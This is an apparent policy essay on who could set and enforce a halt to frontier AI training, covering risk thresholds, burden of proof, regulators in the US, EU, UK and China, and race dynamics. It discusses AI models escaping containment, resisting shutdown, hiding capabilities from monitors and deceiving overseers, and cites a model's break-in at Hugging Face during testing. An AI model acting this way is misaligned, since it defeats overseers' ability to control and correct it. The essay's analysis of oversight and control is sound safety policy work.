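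The FAA's response between the crashes is at least as relevant to a halt on AI training. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft within a day. The FAA did so two days later, after most other major regulators had acted, and President Trump announced the decision.

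AI institutes are less exposed to the first of these failures for now, because their own staff run the tests. But an institute with too few staff for the number of models would be tempted to let developers do more of the testing, as the FAA was. The evaluators embedded at Anthropic are better placed to stay independent than Boeing's were, because METR employs them.

The delay in grounding the aircraft is harder to guard against. The FAA had the legal power to ground it and an alarming estimate of the risk, yet it gave the manufacturer time to find a fix. An AI institute would probably have weaker evidence, because there is no comparable accident record from which to estimate the risk. A developer could ask the institute for a few more weeks, and the institute's government might support the request.

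### The regulator that promoted nuclear power

A 1954 law gave the US Atomic Energy Commission the conflicting tasks of encouraging civilian nuclear power and making sure that the power plants were safe. Critics argued that the first task interfered with the second, particularly in the early 1970s, when some government laboratory researchers testified that they had doubts about the rules for emergency cooling systems.

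Congress abolished the commission in 1974. It gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which started work in January 1975, and research and promotion to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The regulator's five commissioners serve fixed terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party.

The old commission is the closest parallel to the American AI centre, which must also both find dangers and help an industry win. But the commission licensed reactors and spent a great deal on developing them, while the centre does neither. Much of the centre's conflict of interest comes from the department above it, whose main job is economic growth.

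The split also took time to work. In 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator, many of whose staff had come from the old one. The split did not end political pressure either. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the regulator to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners without giving a cause.

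Some members of Congress have discussed a similar separation for AI by moving the centre out of the Commerce Department. According to Transformer, it could go to the Department of Energy or the Department of War, among others. The Department of Energy inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional role, and the Department of War is the customer whose demands Anthropic refused.

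## Who should set the threshold?

Even a skilled and independent institute couldn't tell from its tests alone when to call a halt. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) combines several tests into one loss-of-control score, which has a correlation of 0.84 with how often models fail in simulations of long, risky tasks. A regulator could base a threshold on such a score, but even if the score predicted the danger perfectly, someone would still have to decide how much danger to accept.

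### From accepted risk to a capability threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe how to get from an accepted level of risk to a level of ability that an institute can test for:

1. Decide how much risk to accept, stated as the probability and severity of a harm over some period.
2. Build a risk model, which maps the steps by which an AI system could cause that harm and estimates how likely each step is.
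3. Find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold.

Deciding how much risk to accept depends on values, while estimating the steps depends mostly on evidence. Values also shape the risk model, because someone has to choose which harms count and how cautiously to treat an uncertain estimate.

Here is a made-up example. A parliament accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a developer's model escapes and nobody can bring it back under control. Experts estimate that the model has a 1% chance of trying to escape in a given year, and that an attempt has a 10% chance of getting past the containment. If p is the chance that an escaped model keeps itself running despite efforts to stop it, then:

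annual risk = 0.01 × 0.1 × p

The risk reaches the parliament's limit when p is 10%, so the developer would have to halt once the model could survive more than one time in ten. If the parliament accepted only a 1 in 100,000 chance, the threshold would fall to 1%. The institute would then need about ten times as many failed attempts in a row to rule out the lower success rate.

The threshold would fall just as far if the parliament kept its original limit and the experts decided that the model was ten times as likely to try to escape. Someone who saw only the final threshold couldn't tell whether the parliament had become more cautious or the experts had raised their estimate of the risk.

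Nobody has reliable numbers for the steps in this example. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies a six-step method to hacking, but loss of control is harder to model. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that nobody can test for loss of control directly, and that it is very difficult to know which observable behaviours indicate it.

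Koessler and colleagues recommend using the accepted level of risk to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on those thresholds. They still want someone to state the accepted risk in advance, because once a model exists, its developer has a strong incentive to conclude that whatever risk it poses is acceptable.

Developers' own thresholds mostly lack this foundation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies use capability as a stand-in for risk and often neglect outside factors that affect how likely harm is. They also often leave out the safety margin that the EU's Code of Practice requires.

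### How two judges can agree on the evidence and disagree about a halt

Suppose that a halt costs C and loss of control costs L, in some unit that covers delayed medicines and lost profits as well as deaths. If p is the probability that continuing leads to loss of control, the expected cost of continuing is p × L. Halting is worth it when:

p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

Suppose two judges look at the same test results and both estimate a 1% probability of loss of control. The lenient judge thinks loss of control would be 50 times as bad as a halt, which means a threshold of 2%, and lets training continue. The strict judge thinks it would be 500 times as bad, which means a threshold of 0.2%, and orders a halt. They already agree on the probability, so better tests wouldn't necessarily resolve their disagreement. They may disagree about how much a human life is worth, or whether to count people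 who haven't been born yet.

The formula assumes that a halt removes the whole risk. If rivals carried on, so that a halt removed only half the risk, the thresholds would double to 4% and 0.4%. A treaty that stopped the rivals too would justify halting at a lower probability, but it would also raise the cost of the halt.

The formula also leaves out whether people can correct a mistake. Governments can lift an unnecessary halt when better evidence arrives, but nobody may be able to reverse a loss of control. This is a reason to halt at a lower probability than C ÷ L, especially if the tests are likely to improve soon. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger safety margin where the harm would be more consequential and harder to reverse.

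Risk also accumulates across models. The lenient judge would approve every model with a 1% risk. If a developer trained six such models a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of losing control at least once would be about 6% in one year (1 − 0.99⁶) and 45% in ten. A limit on the total risk per year would avoid this problem.

Deep uncertainty about p is the hardest thing to fit into the formula. Suppose the judges can't choose between two theories, one implying a probability of 0.1% and the other 10%. The average is about 5%, at which even the lenient judge would halt. But if they used the geometric mean, they would get 1% and disagree again. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions this uncertain. They mention an alternative, robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. It evaluates each option against many plausible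 futures instead of one best guess, but it remains largely untested for advanced AI.

Touzet and colleagues go further and argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero. Other industries have similar rules. An airliner, for example, must be able to climb safely even if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. Engineers can show that an aircraft meets this rule, but Touzet and colleagues concede that nobody can offer such guarantees for current AI systems. If they count loss of control among these harms, their rule would presumably stop the most advanced training until somebody could.

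### How other industries set tolerable risk

Regulators in older industries have had to make similar choices, and Koessler and colleagues collect some of their limits.

| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
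| Transport of dangerous substances in the UK | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable below 1 in a million |
| Fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable above 1 in a billion a year, acceptable below 1 in 100 billion |

The Swiss limits are 100,000 times as strict as the British ones for the same number of deaths. The limits cover different activities, but evidence alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

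In many industries with two risk limits, a company whose risk falls between them must keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Koessler and colleagues found three main ways that regulators choose thresholds. Some look at the risks people already accept, for example when they drive. Few regulators have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Shipping regulators have, but they took their ratio of benefit to risk from aviation, using airline revenue to measure the benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, because it may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery. Most regulators seem to have simply copied their thresholds from another industry or country.

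Barten takes his example threshold of 0.002% a year from nuclear reactors, but a probability that is tolerable for a reactor may be far too high for AI. No reactor accident could kill nearly as many people as losing control of AI might. If losing control killed all 8 billion people, a 0.002% annual risk would mean 160,000 expected deaths a year.

Some nuclear rules do take the size of the accident into account. The Dutch limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people is:

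10⁻⁵ ÷ N² per year

An accident that kills 100 people must therefore be 100 times less likely than one that kills 10. Nobody designed this formula for human extinction, but at 8 billion deaths it gives a limit of about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year. Nuclear regulation can thus supply one limit for AI that is arguably too loose and another that no developer could show it had met.

AI developers, officials and representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries discussed the comparison at a session held by AISI and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD post that shares its main title with Koessler and colleagues' paper, summarises the discussion. Some participants doubted that similar limits would work for AI, which has little accident history and a very wide range of uses. Others replied that nuclear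 power was also new when people started discussing limits for it. The participants acknowledged that thresholds are "laden with value judgements" and warned that stating them as probabilities can hide this.

### What experts told the OECD and Oxford researchers

The most direct evidence on who experts think should set thresholds is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* by Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025). In autumn 2024, they invited 379 people, about 70% of them from the OECD's network of AI experts and the rest AI researchers from outside it, and 166 responded. Those who gave their sector were spread fairly evenly across universities, government, companies and civil society, but nearly half of those who gave their country were in the United States or Britain. A separate public consultation attracted 45 people.

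The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Fewer than 130 answered the question about who should set thresholds.

| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
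| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The survey didn't ask about AI safety institutes separately. If respondents thought of an institute as part of government, the results suggest they would prefer that it not set the threshold alone. They were much more supportive of public bodies checking whether a model had crossed a threshold. State actors scored 0.89 as checkers, though accredited third parties scored higher, at 1.28.

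The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can affect how people set them (1.54). The statement that capability thresholds should determine when to pause development was among those that divided them most (0.50 on average). Support rose to 0.83 when the statement specified that the company couldn't put adequate protections in place, and to 1.27 for "red lines", meaning capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the protections. The experts were neutral on average (0.00) on whether exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision rule, mainly because they considered current risk estimates unreliable.

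People working for companies were less supportive of the idea that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold. They gave it an average score of 0.5, compared with 1.3 from everyone else.

These results are weak evidence of how many experts want thresholds at all. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked respondents whether thresholds were a good idea, and that their questions may have implied they were. The answers are also two years old, and AI has changed a great deal since.

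### Experts, elected bodies or a state-run project

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty leaves experts to set the compute threshold that triggers testing. *New AI Safety Treaty Paper Out*, a summary by the treaty's proponents, calls AI safety institutes "best placed to specify and revise" it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* also favours independent institutes for a related task, deciding who may use which AI systems. It argues that self-classification by companies is fast but lacks independent verification, while limits set by regulators are authoritative but slow and coarse.

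Speed is a good reason to leave compute thresholds to experts. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion to revise them as often as every couple of months, which few legislatures could manage. The EU AI Act already lets the AI Office revise the Act's compute threshold. But that threshold only selects models for closer scrutiny. It doesn't settle how much risk of loss of control to accept, and knowing how to test a model doesn't qualify anyone to decide that for the public. Participants in the OECD discussion also worried about groupthink among the people who set thresholds.

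Elected bodies could choose the accepted risk and leave experts to work out the capability threshold. Several papers propose something close to this. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, and *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that they do so through democratically legitimate processes. Touzet and colleagues describe a possible system in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits that society has already set.

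Regulators aren't elected, but the FAA sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents in American aviation. A legislature might similarly ask an AI regulator to propose a figure, consult the public and return to it for approval. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that neither engineers nor companies certifying themselves can make this choice, and found that no major jurisdiction had yet made it for AI. The public may not already agree on a figure, in which case this process would have to create that agreement.

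The legislature would also need to say whether the limit applies to each developer or to all of them together. If five developers could each run a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, the total could be five times that. American regulators dealt with a similar problem in rocket launches. They used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for the risks from explosive debris, toxic gas and blast, but later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

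An institute could loosen the limit without telling anyone. In the example of the escaping model, it could raise the capability threshold tenfold just by assuming the model was a tenth as likely to try to escape. Publishing the risk model would let outsiders spot this, although the institute might have to withhold some details for security reasons. Even so, dividing the work this way is better than giving all of it to experts, because voters can hold politicians responsible for the accepted risk and other experts can challenge the estimates.

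A state-run project might not have to impose a threshold on competing companies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examines what would happen if the US government took direct control of developing AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. She doesn't recommend this, but thinks one clear advantage would be that the project could adopt a single set of "pause thresholds" without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it.

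In her design, a civilian-led board of technical experts would set the acceptable level of risk, with legal authority from Congress. The team building a model would need approval from a supermajority of the board for each major stage, including the start of training and any use of the model inside the project. Junior technical staff could stop a training run immediately, but they would need approval from increasingly senior people to keep it stopped.

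Ending the race between American companies wouldn't end the race with China, and might intensify it. The project would probably exist to build powerful AI before America's adversaries do, so its board would face the same conflict between promoting a technology and keeping it safe as the old Atomic Energy Commission. The board would also consist of experts, so the project wouldn't by itself give the public more say over how much risk to accept. The project's rules for pausing are more promising than its centralisation, and a regulator could apply many of them to private companies.

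### Who has to prove what?

Whoever sets the threshold must also decide what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement about this. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes policymakers will have to show a model is dangerous before they can stop it. He therefore wants tests that would clearly persuade them and the public, such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who proposed an international cap on training compute, think developers should have to provide "affirmative evidence of safety".

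Righetti's approach is harder to apply to loss of control than to weapons. The most convincing evidence that a model can escape human control would be a real escape, which is what the halt is supposed to prevent. An institute could simulate one, but the developer could object that the simulation was unrealistic.

The burden of proof can matter more than the threshold. Suppose that the institute can only say that the probability of loss of control lies within some range. If it has to show danger, it can order a halt only when the whole range is above the threshold. If the developer has to show safety, training can continue only when the whole range is below it. The lenient and strict judges would then reach these decisions:

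| Range of estimates | Judge's threshold | If the institute must show danger | If the developer must show safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 5% | 2% (lenient) | Continue | Halt |
| 0.01% to 5% | 0.2% (strict) | Continue | Halt |
| 0.5% to 1.5% | 2% (lenient) | Continue | Continue |
| 0.5% to 1.5% | 0.2% (strict) | Halt | Halt |

When the range is wide, the burden of proof determines the decision, even if the judges have different values. Their values decide it only when the range is narrow enough that the burden makes no difference. Current tests have a lot of measurement error, so the present situation is probably closer to the wide case. Governments that spent years negotiating a threshold but left the burden of proof vague may therefore have settled the less important question.

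There is a good case for putting the burden of proof on developers. They have most of the evidence, and a mistaken halt is easier to reverse than a loss of control. The US Navy applies a strict version of this rule to submarine safety. According to Touzet and colleagues, it won't certify a submarine without evidence that others can verify, however well the builders did their work.

The main objection is that developers may be unable to meet the standard even when their models are safe. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this. She wants her project to require a safety case at every stage, but she doubts that anyone will be able to write a watertight one for very advanced models in time, so she concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. People who share Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the state must justify its restrictions would find this unacceptable.

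A safety case could also persuade an institute and still be wrong. Ziosi and colleagues note that engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies, and that no safety case can rule out risks nobody has thought of. They worry that relying on safety cases for advanced AI may create a false sense of safety.

The burden of proof could vary by model. While a model still lacked some ability it would need to escape, the law could let training continue unless the institute showed danger. Once tests showed that the model had all those abilities, the developer would have to show that continuing was safe. A legislature could set this threshold cautiously, because a developer whose model crossed it would have to make its case but wouldn't have to stop at once.

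## Who could enforce a halt?

If AISI concluded that a model still in training was too close to loss of control and the developer disagreed, AISI could warn British ministers and its American counterpart, but neither has a legal power designed to stop a training run. Governments have more power over finished models, and in 2026 they began to use it.

| | Who would hear of the finding | Who could act | Does the power reach training? |
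|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The developer, the American centre and the agencies that test with it | The Commerce Department, by restricting access to the model under export law | Only indirectly, by keeping foreign staff from working on the model |
| European Union | The AI Office, if it asked or somebody reported the finding | The Commission, by demanding changes, keeping the model off the European market or fining the developer | Only indirectly, by threatening later sales |
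| United Kingdom | The developer and ministers | Nobody | No |

### What American officials can do now

The American centre, CAISSI (called CAISI until October 2026), would probably be the first body in Washington to learn of a worrying test result. It can pass the result on, but it can't order anyone to act on it. Developers often give the centre models with safeguards reduced or removed, and experts from other agencies can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

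President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a second channel. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks, decides which systems are "covered frontier models" based only on how good they are at hacking. A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. The developer can then let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

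These arrangements are voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on advanced models authorises a mandatory licence for their "development, publication, release, or distribution". The order doesn't mention loss of control, and a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at deceiving its overseers would fall outside its scope.

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the White House had finished the detailed framework by 3 August, but an official wouldn't describe its contents. Even the companies that officials were about to brief, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, hadn't seen the details on the day of the meeting, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White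 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voluntarily disclosed that the company had submitted Astra.

According to details leaked to Axios and relayed in The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), the framework covers only closed models and limits how a developer's own staff can use a new model during the 30-day review. If that is accurate, the limit on staff use is the nearest thing to a halt in the American system, because for a month the developer couldn't make full use of the model to build the next one. But the review is voluntary, and the model would already exist. The exemption for open models is hard to justify on safety grounds, since nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

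The secrecy would make a verdict against a developer harder to defend. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* says officials should hide details that would help an attacker, but have no reason to hide the criteria or the definition of a covered model. Without that criteria and definition, outsiders can't tell whether officials judged a model on its merits or acted out of political favour or a grudge. Around the end of October, the administration declined to give key documents to the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement they had reached after a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

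### Stopping a model with export law

The order ruled out requiring a licence under its own terms, but ten days later the Commerce Department required one under a different law. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. His letter gave no reasons and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again.

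According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the letter's ban on foreign persons included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States until the second letter exempted them for Mythos 5. If Commerce applied the same rule to a model still in training, the developer's foreign researchers would have to stop working on it, which could seriously delay the run even if no one ordered it to stop.

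The legal basis for Commerce's use of export controls is shaky. Mondaq calls it novel for Commerce to treat a model as a controlled item and access to it as an export. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export controls deal with things that cross borders, whereas these models' weights stay in the United States. A training run inside one American data centre looks even less like an export.

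The decision began with information from Amazon, not with an institute's verdict. One of Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and its chief executive told the government. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The episode shows that the US government can take a leading model offline within hours, but not that it has a reliable way of deciding when to do so.

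### What Congress might add

The American AI Security Act would make government review compulsory. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a powerful model, along with information about its training and safety tests, before its first release and after any substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days to examine the model and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment.

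If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. So the bill puts the burden on the government, and a slow review has the same effect as a favourable one. The workload could be considerable. If five developers each released a model every two months, the NSA would receive 30 a year. The average number under review at any time would be:

30 × (30 ÷ 365) ≈ 2.5 models, or about 5 if every review took 60 days

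Modified versions would add to that. A few understaffed months could let several models through with no verdict at all.

The reviews would cover hacking and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but not loss of control. Gottheimer said the bill "isn’t about stopping AI" (New Jersey 101.5, *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*).

The AI Kill Switch Act, a July bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to slow down or shut down their most powerful systems. It would also let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office. The Next Web reports that the triggers include a model resisting a shutdown, hiding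 a capability from its monitors, killing at least 10 people, or causing $100 million in damage. A company that defied an order could pay up to $20 million a day.

The bill's shutdown power may not cover the kind of incident its sponsors cite, the Hugging Face break-in. That happened during an internal test of an unreleased model. The power applies to deployed models, Tom's Hardware reports, and the bill exempts adversarial tests in controlled conditions. A lawyer could argue that the conditions stopped being controlled once the model got out, but by then the order would come too late. The bill also covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. A developer that kept its best model for its own research might earn nothing from it directly and so escape the law.

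According to MeriTalk, Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed framework of 7 October would have NIST write standards for catastrophic risks, explicitly including loss of human control and agents that escape secure test environments. Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards before releasing their models. Developers would have to report any loss of control over autonomous agents.

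| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Does it name loss of control? | What could the government stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | In force since June | No | Nothing |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced in November | No | Release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July | Not by name in its sponsors' summary, but some triggers describe it | A deployed model |
| Cantwell's framework | Outline only | Yes | Release, if a model failed its audit |

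An older bill, before the U.S. Congress since 2025, defines "loss-of-control scenario" and "scheming behavior". It would require developers of advanced systems to take part in an evaluation programme under the energy secretary.

The political prospects have improved. Democrats will control both houses from January, which could make Cantwell chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a business leaders' group wants the government to have authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. They also report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, which would license private verifiers, to require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. That would bring outside scrutiny closer to training. But Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, complained that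 the July version let the government push companies to fix gaps only once a catastrophe was imminent.

Congress has been slow so far. Eleven bills from the same package cleared a House committee in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### The European Union's powers

The EU has the strongest written powers of the three, and they explicitly cover loss of control. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must address it as one of several large-scale risks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026.

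The Office has a ladder of measures, which 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, sets out article by article:

1. It can demand documents and information (Article 91).
2. It can evaluate the model itself and require access to it (Article 92).
3. It can order corrective measures, up to having the developer withdraw the model (Article 93).
4. It can fine the developer (Article 101).

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fixed sum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. A company that expected to win a race worth far more might just pay the fine, so losing the European market is probably the bigger threat.

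It is less clear whether any of this reaches training. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the AI Act largely exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market, and withdrawing a model removes it only from the European market. The Code of Practice goes further. Its signatories, which don't include Meta, promise to continue developing a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. Each company makes that assessment itself, though the AI Office can question it.

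A developer could respond to a withdrawal order by leaving Europe and continuing to train its models in America. Most wouldn't want to lose so many customers, so the Commission has leverage over companies that sell there. It has much less over a company that keeps its most capable model in-house to speed up its own research.

So far the AI Office has used only its mildest power, the request for information. It sent the first requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as the 29th, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the 24th. In one set of requests, the Office asked developers about security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Such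 requests can be a first step toward an evaluation, but they don't show that the Commission would order a big American company to withdraw its best model.

The EU would face heavy pressure not to enforce a halt. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that after the EU fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the bloc of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay a big price. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. Counted from August, the six months end in early February.

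The Office may also be slow to learn of trouble. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. Since then the Commission has opened a confidential whistleblower channel. It has also assembled a panel of 60 independent experts to support enforcement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Under the Act, the panel can formally alert the Office to a systemic risk, which gives the Office grounds for an evaluation.

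### The United Kingdom's lack of powers

Britain's AISI is the best-funded institute, but it has no legal power to act on its findings. Ministers also have no power over AI training that it could ask them to use. In July 2024, the government said it would seek legislation covering the developers of the most powerful models. Its new security plans in October 2026 still included no new regulatory powers, and the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the omission.

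AISI could still publish its finding, or threaten to. Customers, insurers and the developer's own staff might react. The finding might have its greatest legal effect in the EU rather than the UK, because the EU's AI Office could treat it as a reason to open an evaluation.

A British law would have some effect even though most of the leading developers are American. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Parliament could impose duties on its managers and researchers even if the company's chips were abroad. With other developers, Britain could only threaten to close its own market, which is much smaller than the EU's.

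### Should whoever tests also enforce?

An obvious remedy for these gaps is to give the judgement to a body that can already issue orders. A regulator can demand information, whereas AISI could do little when it lost early access to some American models for part of September. A regulator that runs its own tests can also act without first persuading another agency, and avoiding a week of meetings between departments might matter if an escape could happen within hours.

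An agency like the NSA has the further advantage of already employing skilled hackers and knowing how to guard secrets from foreign spies. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. After the July incident, AISI needed help from Britain's cyber security agency to make its tests safer.

But the NSA is a poor choice to judge loss of control. Hacking ability is only part of what a model would need to escape, and skill in breaking into networks doesn't make someone good at telling whether a model is hiding its abilities. The agency also gathers intelligence by exploiting software flaws, so it might prefer to have a model that finds them rather than stop it. And because most of the agency's work is classified, it can't easily explain to the public why a company has to stop.

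One reason to separate testers from enforcers is candour. In the 1970s, American aviation officials wanted pilots to report their own near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976 and still runs the system. Developers have a similar reason to be more open with an institute that can't stop their training runs. AISI has had much of its access without that power.

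Separating testers from the power to halt a run may also keep them more honest. If a bad result automatically stopped a run worth billions, the testers would be under pressure to interpret it more favourably. The FAA had to decide whether its own alarming estimate justified grounding the 737 MAX, and it waited. American accident investigators work for a separate board that can criticise the FAA but can't ground an aircraft, so they have less to lose by being blunt.

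When testing is separate from enforcement, the enforcer can ignore the tester. The American centre is already separate from the officials who restrict models, and in 2026 it had little influence on them. A separate tester can put pressure on the enforcer only if other people know what it found, which is why the order to stop publishing assessments did so much damage.

On balance, separation looks better for judging loss of control, provided the law guarantees the institute's access. The argument about candour would then matter less, because developers would have to cooperate, but the argument about honest tests would still apply.

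### Would a halt just move the lead elsewhere?

Even a government with every power it wanted might hesitate to use it. If an American developer stops and a Chinese one doesn't, the halt uses up some of the American lead:

remaining lead = current lead − length of the halt

AISI put the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, and the American centre's estimates in 2026 ranged from about four months to eight. If the United States halted for three months while Chinese developers carried on at their usual speed, it would still be one to five months ahead. A nine-month halt would put it behind on every estimate.

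The race is therefore a weak argument against a short halt, but a strong one against a long halt by one country alone. Thirty days is at most a quarter of the estimated lead. The Blaze argues that even a 30-day review gives China more time to steal from American companies and overtake them, and that the United States should speed up instead. But a halt doesn't make weights easier to steal, and a thief would get a less capable model than if training had continued.

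Most people who want a slowdown want it to last longer than a month. In September, Dario Amodei said that an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time on alignment. That is longer than America's lead, and Amodei acknowledges parts of his plan would need coordination with other governments, including authoritarian ones. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research.

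Chip controls could slow China down enough for the United States to halt for longer without losing its lead. Lau and colleagues describe a proposal in Congress to permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Its supporters mostly want the United States to stay ahead, not to halt. If the Chinese government saw the controls as an attempt to hold China back, it would also have less reason to join a treaty, so the controls may make a joint halt harder to achieve.

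The lead could also pass to another American company, and much sooner, because the leading American developers are closer to each other than to their Chinese rivals. They could agree to slow down together, but they would risk an antitrust suit. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

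The suit may well fail. American courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, and saying publicly that everyone should slow down isn't the same as agreeing to do it. But the threat of damages gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even sensible cooperation. A government-imposed halt would avoid much of this problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than making a deal.

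### China and the problem of accepting each other's verdicts

China has said for years that people must stay in control of AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative called for this just before the 2023 Bletchley summit, where China signed the declaration. China's nearest counterpart to the institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which a group of universities and research organisations launched in February 2025. It has so far mainly represented Chinese experts abroad and, unlike AISI, isn't a government testing agency.

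Formal rules also give Chinese officials more power over release than over training. Companies must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The rules for generative AI exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. In practice, though, the government can probably stop any Chinese company. In 2020, regulators halted the record share offering of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. China may be the country best able to enforce a halt, but its halt may also be the hardest for foreigners to verify.

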